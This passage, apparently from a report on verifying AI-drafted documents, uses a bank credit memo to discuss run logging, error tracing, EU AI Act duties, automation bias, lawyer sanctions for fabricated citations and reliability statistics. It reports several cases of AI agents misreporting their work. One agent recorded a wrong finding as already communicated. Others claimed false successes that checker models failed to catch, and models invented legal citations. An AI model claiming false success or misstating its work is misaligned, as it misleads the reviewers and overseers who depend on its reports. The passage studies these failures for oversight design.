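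Other kinds of statement need different links. A calculated figure should link to the program that produced it and to the program's inputs. The recommendation should link to the statements that support it. If an officer corrects the factory's value, the harness can use these links to list every sentence that depends on it, including any claim that the factory covers the new loan.

The model writes the links, so they can be wrong too. Code can confirm that the passage exists and that the model received it before writing the statement. But the model could have taken the due date from the forecast and then linked to a passage in the loan agreement because a signed agreement looks like a better source. A link shows the officer where to look for support, which may not be where the model got the statement. Smyth and colleagues mention recent research on "ledgers" that connect an agent's claims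 with its actions as well as with documents. These ledgers would also cover statements such as "the agent searched all 12 files for legal disputes".

### Tracing the wrong valuation

Suppose a surveyor visits the factory a year after the loan and values it at £2.2 million. The bank wants to know why the memo gave £3 million.

The link leads to page 7 of the valuation report and to tool call 14, in which the agent searched the report for "market value". The search tool returned the 200 characters around the match, which included the £3 million but not the paragraph's opening words, "assuming completion of the planned extension". The model-input field shows that no later call brought in the rest of the paragraph, so the model never received the condition.

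The entries for the checks show why nobody noticed the error. A rule confirmed that £3 million appeared in the valuation. The model checker received the same 200-character extract as the agent and found that the extract supported the statement. The approval entry shows that the officer signed the version with the wrong value.

The cause is therefore in the harness, and the bank can fix it by having the search tool return whole paragraphs to both the agent and the checker. It can also search its old run records for memos in which a valuation figure came from a shortened extract, much as Fujitsu searched for duplicated pouch numbers. Without those records, the bank would have to reread every valuation.

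If the whole paragraph had been in the model's input, the bank would have found the exact model call that received the right evidence and produced the wrong statement, but no line of code to correct. It could still use that call to test a new prompt or model.

An omission can't be traced through a link, because there is no statement to link from. The bank would instead search the model-input field for the clause on the first lender's consent to find out why the memo left it out. If the clause never reached the model, the bank should change how the agent retrieves documents. If the clause did reach the model, the model left it out, and better retrieval won't help.

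### Reconstruction and replay

The bank traced the valuation by reconstructing the run, which means working out what happened from stored data without running the model again. Replaying the run would require the model to produce the same memo from the same inputs, which a hosted model may not do because other customers' traffic can affect its output. Reconstruction doesn't depend on the model producing the same memo, and it still works after the supplier has withdrawn the model.

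A record of the agent's actions can also reveal mistakes that never reached the document. Eminovic and colleagues describe a run in which GLM-5.3 prepared a summary of who had been told about a CT scan. The scan had unexpectedly found a blood clot in the lungs, and no document showed that anyone had passed this on. After reading the documents in its first nine calls, the agent tried in the tenth to save a summary that also listed a finding from the previous day's chest X-ray and recorded it as already communicated. A doctor could have concluded that somebody had already passed on the CT results. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to a different examination. In its next three calls, the agent removed the statement, asked for someone to communicate the clot in person, and reported completion. The final summary contains no sign of the mistake, but the record shows that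 the rule blocked it, which gives the hospital evidence that the rule is worth keeping.

The bank can replay parts of a run even if it can't replay the whole run. Rule-based checks give the same result on the same stored draft, so the bank can rerun all of them. It can also repeat a single model call many times to test a suspected cause. If the model wrote "£3 million" without the condition in 48 of 50 attempts with the short extract, and in 2 of 50 with the whole paragraph, the bank could be fairly confident that the short extract caused the error. This test is less reliable if the model the bank runs today differs from the one that wrote the memo.

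### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the developer and the organisation that uses the system. The article lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. For other high-risk systems, the developer chooses what to log, so a system could perhaps comply with a much less detailed record than the one described here.

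The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. For the high-risk uses that the Act lists by purpose, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Many consequential documents fall outside the duty. The Act's list includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals but not of companies, so Article 12 would not cover the furniture maker's memo. It probably would cover a similar memo about a carpenter who borrows in their own name. The list also includes systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, but not those that help a lawyer draft a brief.

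Other articles require developers and users to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Banks must keep them as part of the records that financial law already requires. Six months would be far too short for the furniture maker's five-year loan. An error in the due date of its older loan might go unnoticed until that loan falls due in 2028. The bank would do better to keep the record for as long as anyone could dispute the loan.

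### Storage, confidentiality and length

Storing text costs little because it takes up so little space. Suppose the agent takes 60 turns and its input grows steadily to 150,000 tokens, or about 600 kilobytes. If the harness stored the whole input at every turn, each run would need about 18 megabytes, and 10,000 memos a year would need 180 gigabytes. If it stored each piece of text once and recorded which pieces the model received at each turn, 10,000 memos would need about 6 gigabytes. Scanned files are larger, but the bank has to keep those anyway, and the record can refer to them by fingerprint.

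Confidentiality is a bigger problem because the record is a second copy of everything the agent read. For the furniture maker, that includes bank statements and the names of customers who haven't paid. For a clinic, it could include a patient's whole conversation with a doctor, even though only a few lines belong in the note. An engineer who needs to find out why a tool call failed may have no right to see any of this. The bank can give engineers the times, versions and error messages, and keep the text in a separate store that only the credit team and auditors can open. The harness should also remove passwords and keys before it writes an entry.

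Deleting text early reduces the danger, but it also limits what the bank can later establish. If the bank keeps only the fingerprint of the valuation report, it can check whether a copy produced years later is the same file, but without a copy it can't recover what was on page 7 from the fingerprint. Data-protection law may require the bank to delete personal details that an investigation would need, so the bank has to set a retention period for each field before the first run.

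Reading time is the hardest burden to reduce. A record of 150,000 tokens is longer than most novels, and no officer will read one for every memo. The bank could have a second model read it, but Advani's results are discouraging. Five models read records of customer-service runs and tried to separate false successes from genuine ones. The score was the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best score was 0.64, and giving the models the full task specification did not help. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work.

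A much simpler program did better, scoring about 0.83. Advani trained it on labelled runs to recognise words and pairs of words that often accompany false success. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the program found 72% of the false successes and the best model found 13%. About half of the program's flags were false alarms. It also lost much of its accuracy when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, so the bank would have to label some of its own runs first. The models used as checkers are now old, and newer ones may be harder to fool. Advani still recommends comparing the agent's claims directly with the state of the system in high-stakes uses.

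For the credit memo, code can make most of those comparisons from the run record. It can list the files that never reached the model, the tool calls that failed, the statements without a valid link and the checks that someone overrode. The harness can then replace the agent's closing report with a short statement, such as "The model received text from 11 of the 12 files. It received no text from the tax return. Three statements have no source." The wording of this statement depends on what happened in the run, although that does not determine how officers use it when they review the memo.

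## Human review and sign-off

By this point the credit officer has the memo, the check results and a short statement of what happened in the run. Before signing off, the officer is supposed to find the errors that every earlier safeguard missed. Sign-off means that a named person approves the document and takes responsibility if it turns out to be wrong.

A signature can establish who is responsible for a document even when the review misses its errors. If the officer signs without opening the older loan agreement, the bank will know who approved the wrong due date, but it will still have lent the £2 million. In *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one site, a physician assumed that the scribe's notes were accurate even for consultations in languages the physician did not speak, and so had no way to check them.

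### How many errors reviewers find

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and asked them to edit the replies before "sending" them. Four drafts contained a serious error. One misspelt a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic emergency for a stomach bug.

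PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that at least 13 of 20 physicians missed each error in AI-drafted replies to patients, and that the average physician missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited and only one physician corrected all four. Only five noticed the child's emergency. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance.

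The other 14 drafts had no serious errors, and the researchers suspect that this made the physicians less watchful. If so, reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as models improve and errors become rarer. A program could have caught the misspelt drug name by checking it against a list. To catch the child's emergency, a physician had to think about the symptoms in the patient's message instead of judging whether the reply sounded sensible.

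Review works much better in some settings. *For the Record*, an overview of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition errors may be easier to correct because a misheard word often makes a sentence nonsensical, while a language model's mistakes usually read well.

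Many reviewers also don't check every output closely. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals, respondents who used AI for clinical documents said they checked an average of 70% of its outputs line by line. Those who trusted the AI more checked less thoroughly, although 64% had come across a clinically relevant error. The 70% figure is self-reported, so the true figure may well be lower.

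### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Some of the clearest measurements come from medical imaging. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

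| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers had made up the suggestions, which were wrong far more often than those of real products, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that wrong advice can mislead experts, but hospitals can't use it to estimate how often this happens in practice.

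A machine can also mislead people by failing to flag something. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but a credit officer who reads a memo with no warning about existing loans may similarly be less likely to look for the consent clause than one who starts from the files.

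In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. An officer who reviews a junior colleague's memo would probably face some of the same risk. Wrong advice from a language model misled even physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, though the trial had no untrained group and so can't show whether the course helped.

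AI support improves human performance in some tasks. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI-supported readers found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez suggests such systems help because they point to a spot the reader can quickly inspect. Checking a written conclusion, however, takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the credit memo well. An officer can check the older loan's due date in a minute by opening the right page, but has to analyse the application to check the recommendation.

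### Reviewing an agent's steps

A bank could also show the officer what the agent did, because mistakes in the process may be easier to see than mistakes in the memo. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Microsoft in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent answered questions using a web browser, and the interface showed its plan, each action and screenshots.

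In the first study, one task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. The full list of steps was so long and repetitive that many people looked mainly at the final answer.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants did worst with a flowchart of the agent's steps, correctly judging only 39% of the wrong answers. Many accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. They did best, at 65%, with a checklist of what a correct answer required, together with the assumptions the agent had made. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks.

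For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the checklist and linked each item to the evidence. Every participant judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
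| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface saved time but did not help people catch errors. The paper's averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The four-point gain came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old interface. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement. The rise in confidence is still worrying because a confident reviewer is less likely to ask a colleague or check again.

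The checklist may have caused some of that confidence. The researchers wrote its entries by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. The bank can avoid this by having the harness give ticks only for checks that code has run. Participants also tended to check the parts with a clear answer, such as arithmetic, and then missed errors elsewhere. An officer who does the same by recalculating the memo's ratios repeats work that code has already done.

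### How much checking is worthwhile

No officer can check every memo indefinitely, so the bank has to decide how much time to allow. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, adapts a wartime theory of searching to this decision. Suppose a draft contains a serious error with probability $q$. If it does, the officer needs $\kappa$ minutes on average to find the error, and the chance of finding it within $V$ minutes is

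$$1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

Repairing an error takes $R$ minutes. An error that escapes costs somebody $c$ minutes later on.

The officer should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute on average. After $V$ minutes, the chance that the draft still contains an undetected error is $qe^{-V/\kappa}$. The next minute has roughly a $1/\kappa$ chance of revealing an error that is there, which would save $c - R$ minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile until the chance of a remaining error has fallen to

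$$q^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

This takes $\kappa \ln(q/q^{\dagger})$ minutes. If $q$ is below $q^{\dagger}$ from the start, checking isn't worth the time.

Lijo's example uses 5 minutes to find an error, 10 minutes to repair it and 600 minutes lost later, which gives a threshold of about 0.85%. The table also shows an officer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are.

| Drafts with a serious error | Best checking time | Released with an error | Checking time of the overconfident officer | Released with an error |
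|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% | 6.3 minutes | 8.5% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 0.8 minutes | 8.5% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% | None | 3% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

The third column shows that a well-informed officer releases just as many errors when the agent improves from 30% to 3% faulty drafts, because the officer spends less time checking. The released memos become more accurate only once the agent's error rate falls below the threshold. If errors were easier to find, so that the officer needed 2.5 minutes instead of 5 to find one, the share of memos released with an error would fall by half, and the best checking time for an agent with 10% faulty drafts would fall from 12.3 minutes to 7.9.

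At a 10% error rate, the overconfident officer saves about 12 minutes of their own time per memo, which looks efficient if nothing else is measured. Including the time spent dealing with the extra errors, the result is a net loss of 33.5 minutes. An officer who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. For a £2 million loan, an escaped error could do harm equivalent to far more than 600 minutes of work, which would justify more checking.

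The model assumes that each draft contains at most one serious error and that the officer searches at a steady rate. An officer who reads only the memo may never find the missing consent clause, however long they search. Officers also don't know the agent's true error rate unless somebody measures it.

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on AI reviewers, so the results may not hold for people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed briefs with nine financial figures and could look up one source line at a time. The prompt set the time lost at 3 minutes for each lookup and 10 hours for each released error. In one test, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. No errors escaped when the prompt gave this rate correctly. When it gave a rate of 3% instead, Claude looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

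A warning that the 3% figure was unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing. This suggests that the bank should leave an agent's good reputation out of a model checker's prompt.

### The cost of editing

Review also takes time when nothing serious is wrong. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a Dartmouth study that analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors and compared AI drafts with what the doctors would write. The study found that the drafts were often too long, failed to ask follow-up questions or included irrelevant details. For a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea, the AI suggested that her reflux medicine might require a change of diet. The doctor replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

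Adapting the models to individual doctors' styles reduced editing by 26%. The researchers measured how much text would need to change, but have not yet measured how long the changes take. Tim Burdick, a doctor on the team, said colleagues save about 25% of their time on short messages. He guessed that a draft gives a substantial benefit only if less than 30% of it needs editing, and that rewriting 75% may take longer than starting from scratch. A study at New York University found a saving of 7%, or about 20 seconds per reply, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.

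Time saved has to be weighed against any extra errors. Lijo divides the time saved per document by the extra errors per document to find how large the loss from each error must be before the tool stops being worthwhile. If the agent saves the bank four hours per memo but causes one extra serious error in every 100 memos, the break-even loss is 400 hours of work per error, or £24,000 at £60 an hour. That is small compared with a £2 million loan that the firm can't repay.

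### Who answers for the document

US courts hold lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings, whatever tool they use. KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* explains that this rule is long-standing and that lawyers get into trouble for breaking it. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney's AI Mistakes* (2025) reports that in 2025 a Texas judge told a lawyer who blamed AI for false quotations, "I'm pinning my sanctions on your signature."

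In the 2026 Louisiana case, a law clerk's review caught errors, but the lawyer filed Claude's corrections without reading them. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), the judge held that Rule 11 of the federal court rules requires lawyers to at least read the authorities they rely on. The lawyer paid $1,000 and had to take a three-hour course. He told the court that in future "a human with a law degree" would check every citation and quotation as the last step. The check belongs there because any later edit can introduce new errors.

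In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for invented citations and other errors in an emergency motion. The firm had compulsory training on AI and told its lawyers to verify everything. It admitted that its staff had not followed the AI policy and that a separate review of citations had missed the errors, including some that people had made (Above the Law, *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter*, 2026). The corrections numbered about 40. Lawyers at an opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had found the mistakes (CNA, *Sullivan & Cromwell law firm apologizes for AI 'hallucinations' in court filing*). They had a strong reason to look for errors, which a colleague in the same firm may lack.

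Responsibility can extend beyond the person who signs. In an Oregon dispute over a family winery, three briefs cited 15 nonexistent cases. Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) puts the total penalty at $110,204, split between two lawyers in orders issued in December 2025 and March 2026. The lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, was not licensed in Oregon, so Tim Murphy served as local counsel. Murphy told reporters that he "did not write, review, research, sign or submit" the briefs, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. The judge still ordered him to pay $14,206 because a local rule required him to participate meaningfully in the case. The judge also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims, and they have appealed.

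The fine itself was only $15,500, at $500 per nonexistent case and $1,000 per false quotation. The judge added the other side's legal fees because a lawyer who knows the fine for a fake case might decide that it is worth paying. In Lijo's model, an officer checks for long enough only if the officer takes into account the loss from a missed error. When someone else bears that loss, a sanction makes the signer bear part of it. This should encourage more checking, but nobody has shown how much, and counts of court cases can't separate the effect of sanctions from that of better models.

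### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight before any harm occurs. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) summarises it as requiring that people oversee high-risk AI systems and be able to monitor them and detect and deal with anomalies. Article 14 also says that these people should be able to keep the danger of automation bias in mind and must be able to disregard or override the system's output. It sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch.

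Article 14, like the Act's logging duty, does not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as Article 14's start date for the high-risk uses that the Act lists by purpose. Both duties will probably cover a credit memo about an individual borrower but not the one about the furniture maker.

### Should documents carry an AI label?

Some US courts require lawyers to label anything they produced with AI. Supporters want courts to know which briefs to check for fabrications and to be able to tell human work from machine work. Joe Patrice, an editor at Above the Law, told NPR that he expects such rules to become useless. He argues that AI is now part of almost all legal software, so a careful lawyer would have to label everything.

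Naito adds that a court can't verify at scale that unlabelled briefs are free of AI text, so it would still have to check every brief. He also cites experiments in which an AI label made people rate a text as less accurate whether or not it was true. A label may therefore make readers more suspicious without helping them tell true statements from false ones. That suspicion still has some value if it leads a judge's clerk to look up a citation they would otherwise have accepted.

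Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to mark AI-generated text, images and sound in a form that software can detect. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the compliance deadline as 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. Organisations must also disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A government department that signs off an AI-drafted policy paper could therefore publish it without this disclosure, even if the reviewer missed most of its errors.

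The lending committee would learn almost nothing from a label on the credit memo saying that the agent wrote it, since the agent writes every memo. The committee would learn more from a note listing which statements were verified by code, which ones the officer compared with the files, and which ones nobody checked.

### What makes review work

The most obvious improvement is to put the source beside each statement. If the officer clicks on the factory's value and sees the whole paragraph from the valuation report, the condition about the planned extension is hard to miss. The Microsoft results suggest that this will save time, but they are not good evidence that reviewers will catch more errors. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the interface "shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Lijo's model predicts that fewer errors escape review when checking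 is easier, but nobody has tested this on people.

The bank should also direct the officer's attention to what the other checks can't verify. The review page could show which figures code has confirmed and include questions about what the forecast depends on and whether anything restricts new borrowing. The better results for the checklist of requirements and assumptions give this approach some support.

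It may be even better for the officer to skim the source files and write down the main risks before opening the memo. Like the model checker that lists facts first, the officer would then start from the sources and have a chance to notice an omission. Sánchez describes forming a view before consulting the system as part of a sound way to rely on AI, but presents this as a concept, not a tested method.

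Planted errors can show how vigilant the officers are. In one memo out of 30, say, the harness could change a due date or remove an important clause. It would restore the correct version after the officer's decision, before anything reaches the loan record. Biro and colleagues used much the same method. The method measures detection well, but there is no comparable evidence that it keeps reviewers alert. Lijo warns that planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. In his test, the AI reviewer caught 89% of wrong figures copied from another company, which left a duplicate in the draft, and 44% to 67% of the other kinds of error. The bank should therefore plant the kinds of mistake that its agent makes.

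Of the conditions for good human review, enough time has the best evidence from real work. When patent examiners are promoted, their office gives them fewer hours per application. Naito cites research showing that they then search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid.

A reviewer also needs the power to refuse. In a Delaware case, the local lawyer said he had received a faulty brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found he had broken the rules of professional conduct but fined only the other two lawyers. A credit officer who gets the memo an hour before the committee meets is in a similar position. Subpostmasters were in a worse position because they had to settle Horizon's false shortfalls before their branches could continue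 trading.

Finding an error changes nothing unless the reviewer has the power to refuse approval, though no experiment measures how much this power improves review. The bank can protect it by setting a deadline for drafts and by not judging officers on how many memos they approve. Sánchez suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule an AI system, though nobody has validated this as a measure of safety. If an officer has sent back none of the last 200 memos, the memos may have been excellent, or the officer may have stopped reading them. Checking whether the officer caught planted errors would help the bank tell which.

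### When there are more drafts than reviewers can read

All of these measures depend on the number of documents. Naito argues that substantive review is possible only if

$$V \times L \le C$$

where $V$ is now the number of documents, $L$ is the reviewing time each one needs, and $C$ is the total time reviewers have. Beyond that point, reviewers must skip documents or read each one less thoroughly. If they still have to approve everything, their approval becomes a formality.

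Suppose the bank's officers have 60 hours a week for review and a proper review takes three hours, so they can review 20 memos. If the agent allows the bank to produce 60 memos a week, the officers have one hour for each. A better agent may not make up for this. If the share of memos with a serious error falls from 4% to 2% while the number of memos triples, 50% more memos contain serious errors, and the officers have a third of the time to review each memo.

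If the workload keeps growing, hiring only postpones the overload. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years. Naito therefore proposes limiting the work that enters review, using countable features such as length and number of references, so that nobody has to judge a document's quality to decide whether to admit it. Documents above the limit would wait, which would delay some urgent and legitimate cases. Naito hasn't calibrated the model on real institutions.

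The argument is strongest for courts and patent offices, which can't control how much outsiders submit. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. A bank, however, could limit its agent to, say, 20 memos a week and have the harness hold further applications until an officer has three hours free, although some applicants would then wait longer for a decision.

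## Estimating how reliable the whole system is

However many memos its officers can review, the bank needs to know how many released memos will contain a serious error. It can calculate this from the error rates of the separate safeguards or have experts examine a sample of finished memos. It is easy to overstate the result with either method.

### From one statement to a whole memo

The credit memo makes 40 factual statements. Suppose each has a 1% chance of being wrong, and suppose the errors are independent, which means that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that the memo contains at least one error is then

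$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 0.33$$

An agent that gets 99% of its statements right would therefore produce a faulty memo a third of the time. To keep faulty memos to 1%, it would have to get 99.975% of its statements right.

Unless errors are independent, the same 1% error rate could mean that anywhere from 1% to 40% of memos are faulty. The share would be 40% if no memo contained more than one error, and 1% if all 40 statements in every faulty memo were wrong. Real errors probably cluster to some extent, since an agent that reads last year's accounts by mistake will get several figures wrong at once. Counting faulty memos directly is safer for the bank.

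### What 300 clean memos show

Suppose experts examine 300 released memos and find no serious errors. If the true share of faulty memos is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean memos in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The 300 clean memos show only that the error rate is below about 1%, so a bank that writes 1,000 memos a year could still release ten bad ones. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the bank would need 3,000 clean memos, which would take its officers nearly three years to review at 20 a week. One serious error among the 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

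The sample also has to resemble the bank's future work. If all 300 applicants were established manufacturers, the bank would learn little from the result about restaurants or new firms. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the usual engineering definition of reliability doesn't yet fit agents in general, partly because nobody knows what mix of tasks agents will be given. A bank that uses its agent only for credit memos has less of this problem, because it can at least record what kinds of application it receives.

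Repeated runs on the same application add less evidence than runs on new applications. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on reading official web pages and listing the hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times each. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 runs. If these were 90 independent trials, the upper bound on its error rate would be 3.3%. But a model that reads a page correctly once will probably do so again. If each chemical counts as one trial, the bound is 28%.

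Finally, the calculation assumes that the experts notice every serious error. If they miss 70% of the faulty memos, finding no serious errors in 300 memos is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3.3%.

### Why conventional software has the same problem

Aircraft software has to meet far stricter targets, and testing can't show that it meets them either. Butler and Finelli considered a flight program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Such a program would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so engineers running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average for it to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

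Fixing bugs along the way doesn't shorten testing enough. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for programs that run rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough. However, they point out that someone must also determine whether each answer is correct. A bank could run a credit-memo agent on thousands of old applications in a few days, but at three hours per memo, judging 300 of them would take 900 hours.

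Engineers have other grounds for trusting conventional software. They can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification for every permitted input, including untested ones. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that life-critical systems need this kind of rigour and that engineers must design them simply enough to make a proof possible. Engineers can also inspect the code. Someone reading Horizon's cash-pouch code could have spotted the wrong parameter name before it caused a false shortage. Each year of use also adds to the evidence about a program, as long as nobody changes it or the conditions in which it runs.

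The bank can use all of this for its harness and rule-based checks, but not for the language model, which has no complete specification or readable code and may change.

Even with these advantages, engineers make cautious claims about the reliability of conventional software. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that science can justify only relatively modest claims. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

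### The Princeton reliability measures

A single error rate doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable or how much harm they do. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University therefore divide reliability into four dimensions, with 12 measures in total.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result by similar steps and at similar cost | Five runs of each task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it |
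| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when conditions change | Reworded instructions, altered data formats and deliberate tool faults |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success | Asking the agent to rate its confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm results | A language model that looked for violations and graded them |

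If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$, its outcome consistency on that task is

$$C = 1 - \frac{p(1-p)}{0.25} = (2p-1)^2$$

The variance of the result is $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25. An agent with a success rate of 0.9 scores $0.8^2 = 0.64$. An agent with a success rate of 0.5 scores zero, because the result of each run is then hardest to predict. An agent that always fails scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

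Suppose two agents both succeed in 90% of runs. One has a 90% chance of success on every application and scores 0.64. The other always succeeds on 90% of applications and always fails on the rest, so it scores 1. The bank would do better with the more consistent agent, because officers could learn which applications it gets wrong and write those memos themselves. The less consistent agent could fail on any application, and its chance of getting eight memos right in a row is $0.9^8$, or about 0.43.

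Five runs per task give only a rough estimate of consistency, and the estimate tends to be too high. A task with a true success rate of 0.5 would get a consistency score of 0.2 on average, because chance alone sometimes produces four or five matching results.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Accuracy rose considerably over the period, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

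The improvement was also uneven. Newer models were better at stating how likely they were to be right, and they broke fewer rules. But their outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled failed tools and altered data formats well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations.

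Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still have a high average. They also acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each. Suppliers have released stronger models since, so the bank should repeat the measurements on its own applications instead of relying on the published scores.

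### Multiplying the layers

The simplest way to estimate the combined effect of several safeguards is to multiply. In the radiology study by Eminovic and colleagues, 13.2% of runs ended with a high-severity error despite permissions, rules and a model checker. In the study of AI-drafted replies to patients, physicians missed roughly 70% of serious errors. If the same physicians reviewed the radiology records and missed errors at the same rate, the share of records with a high-severity error would be

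$$0.132 \times 0.70 \approx 0.09$$

The two studies differed in their tasks, models and what they counted as serious, so the 9% only illustrates the method and isn't an estimate for any real hospital or bank.

The multiplication also assumes that reviewers are as good at finding the errors that got past the automatic checks as they are at finding errors in general. This is unlikely, because the checks remove the easiest errors first. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, of which 50 are wrong figures and 50 are weak reasoning. A model checker and an officer each catch half of the 100. Multiplying their miss rates gives an estimate of 25 errors that get past both.

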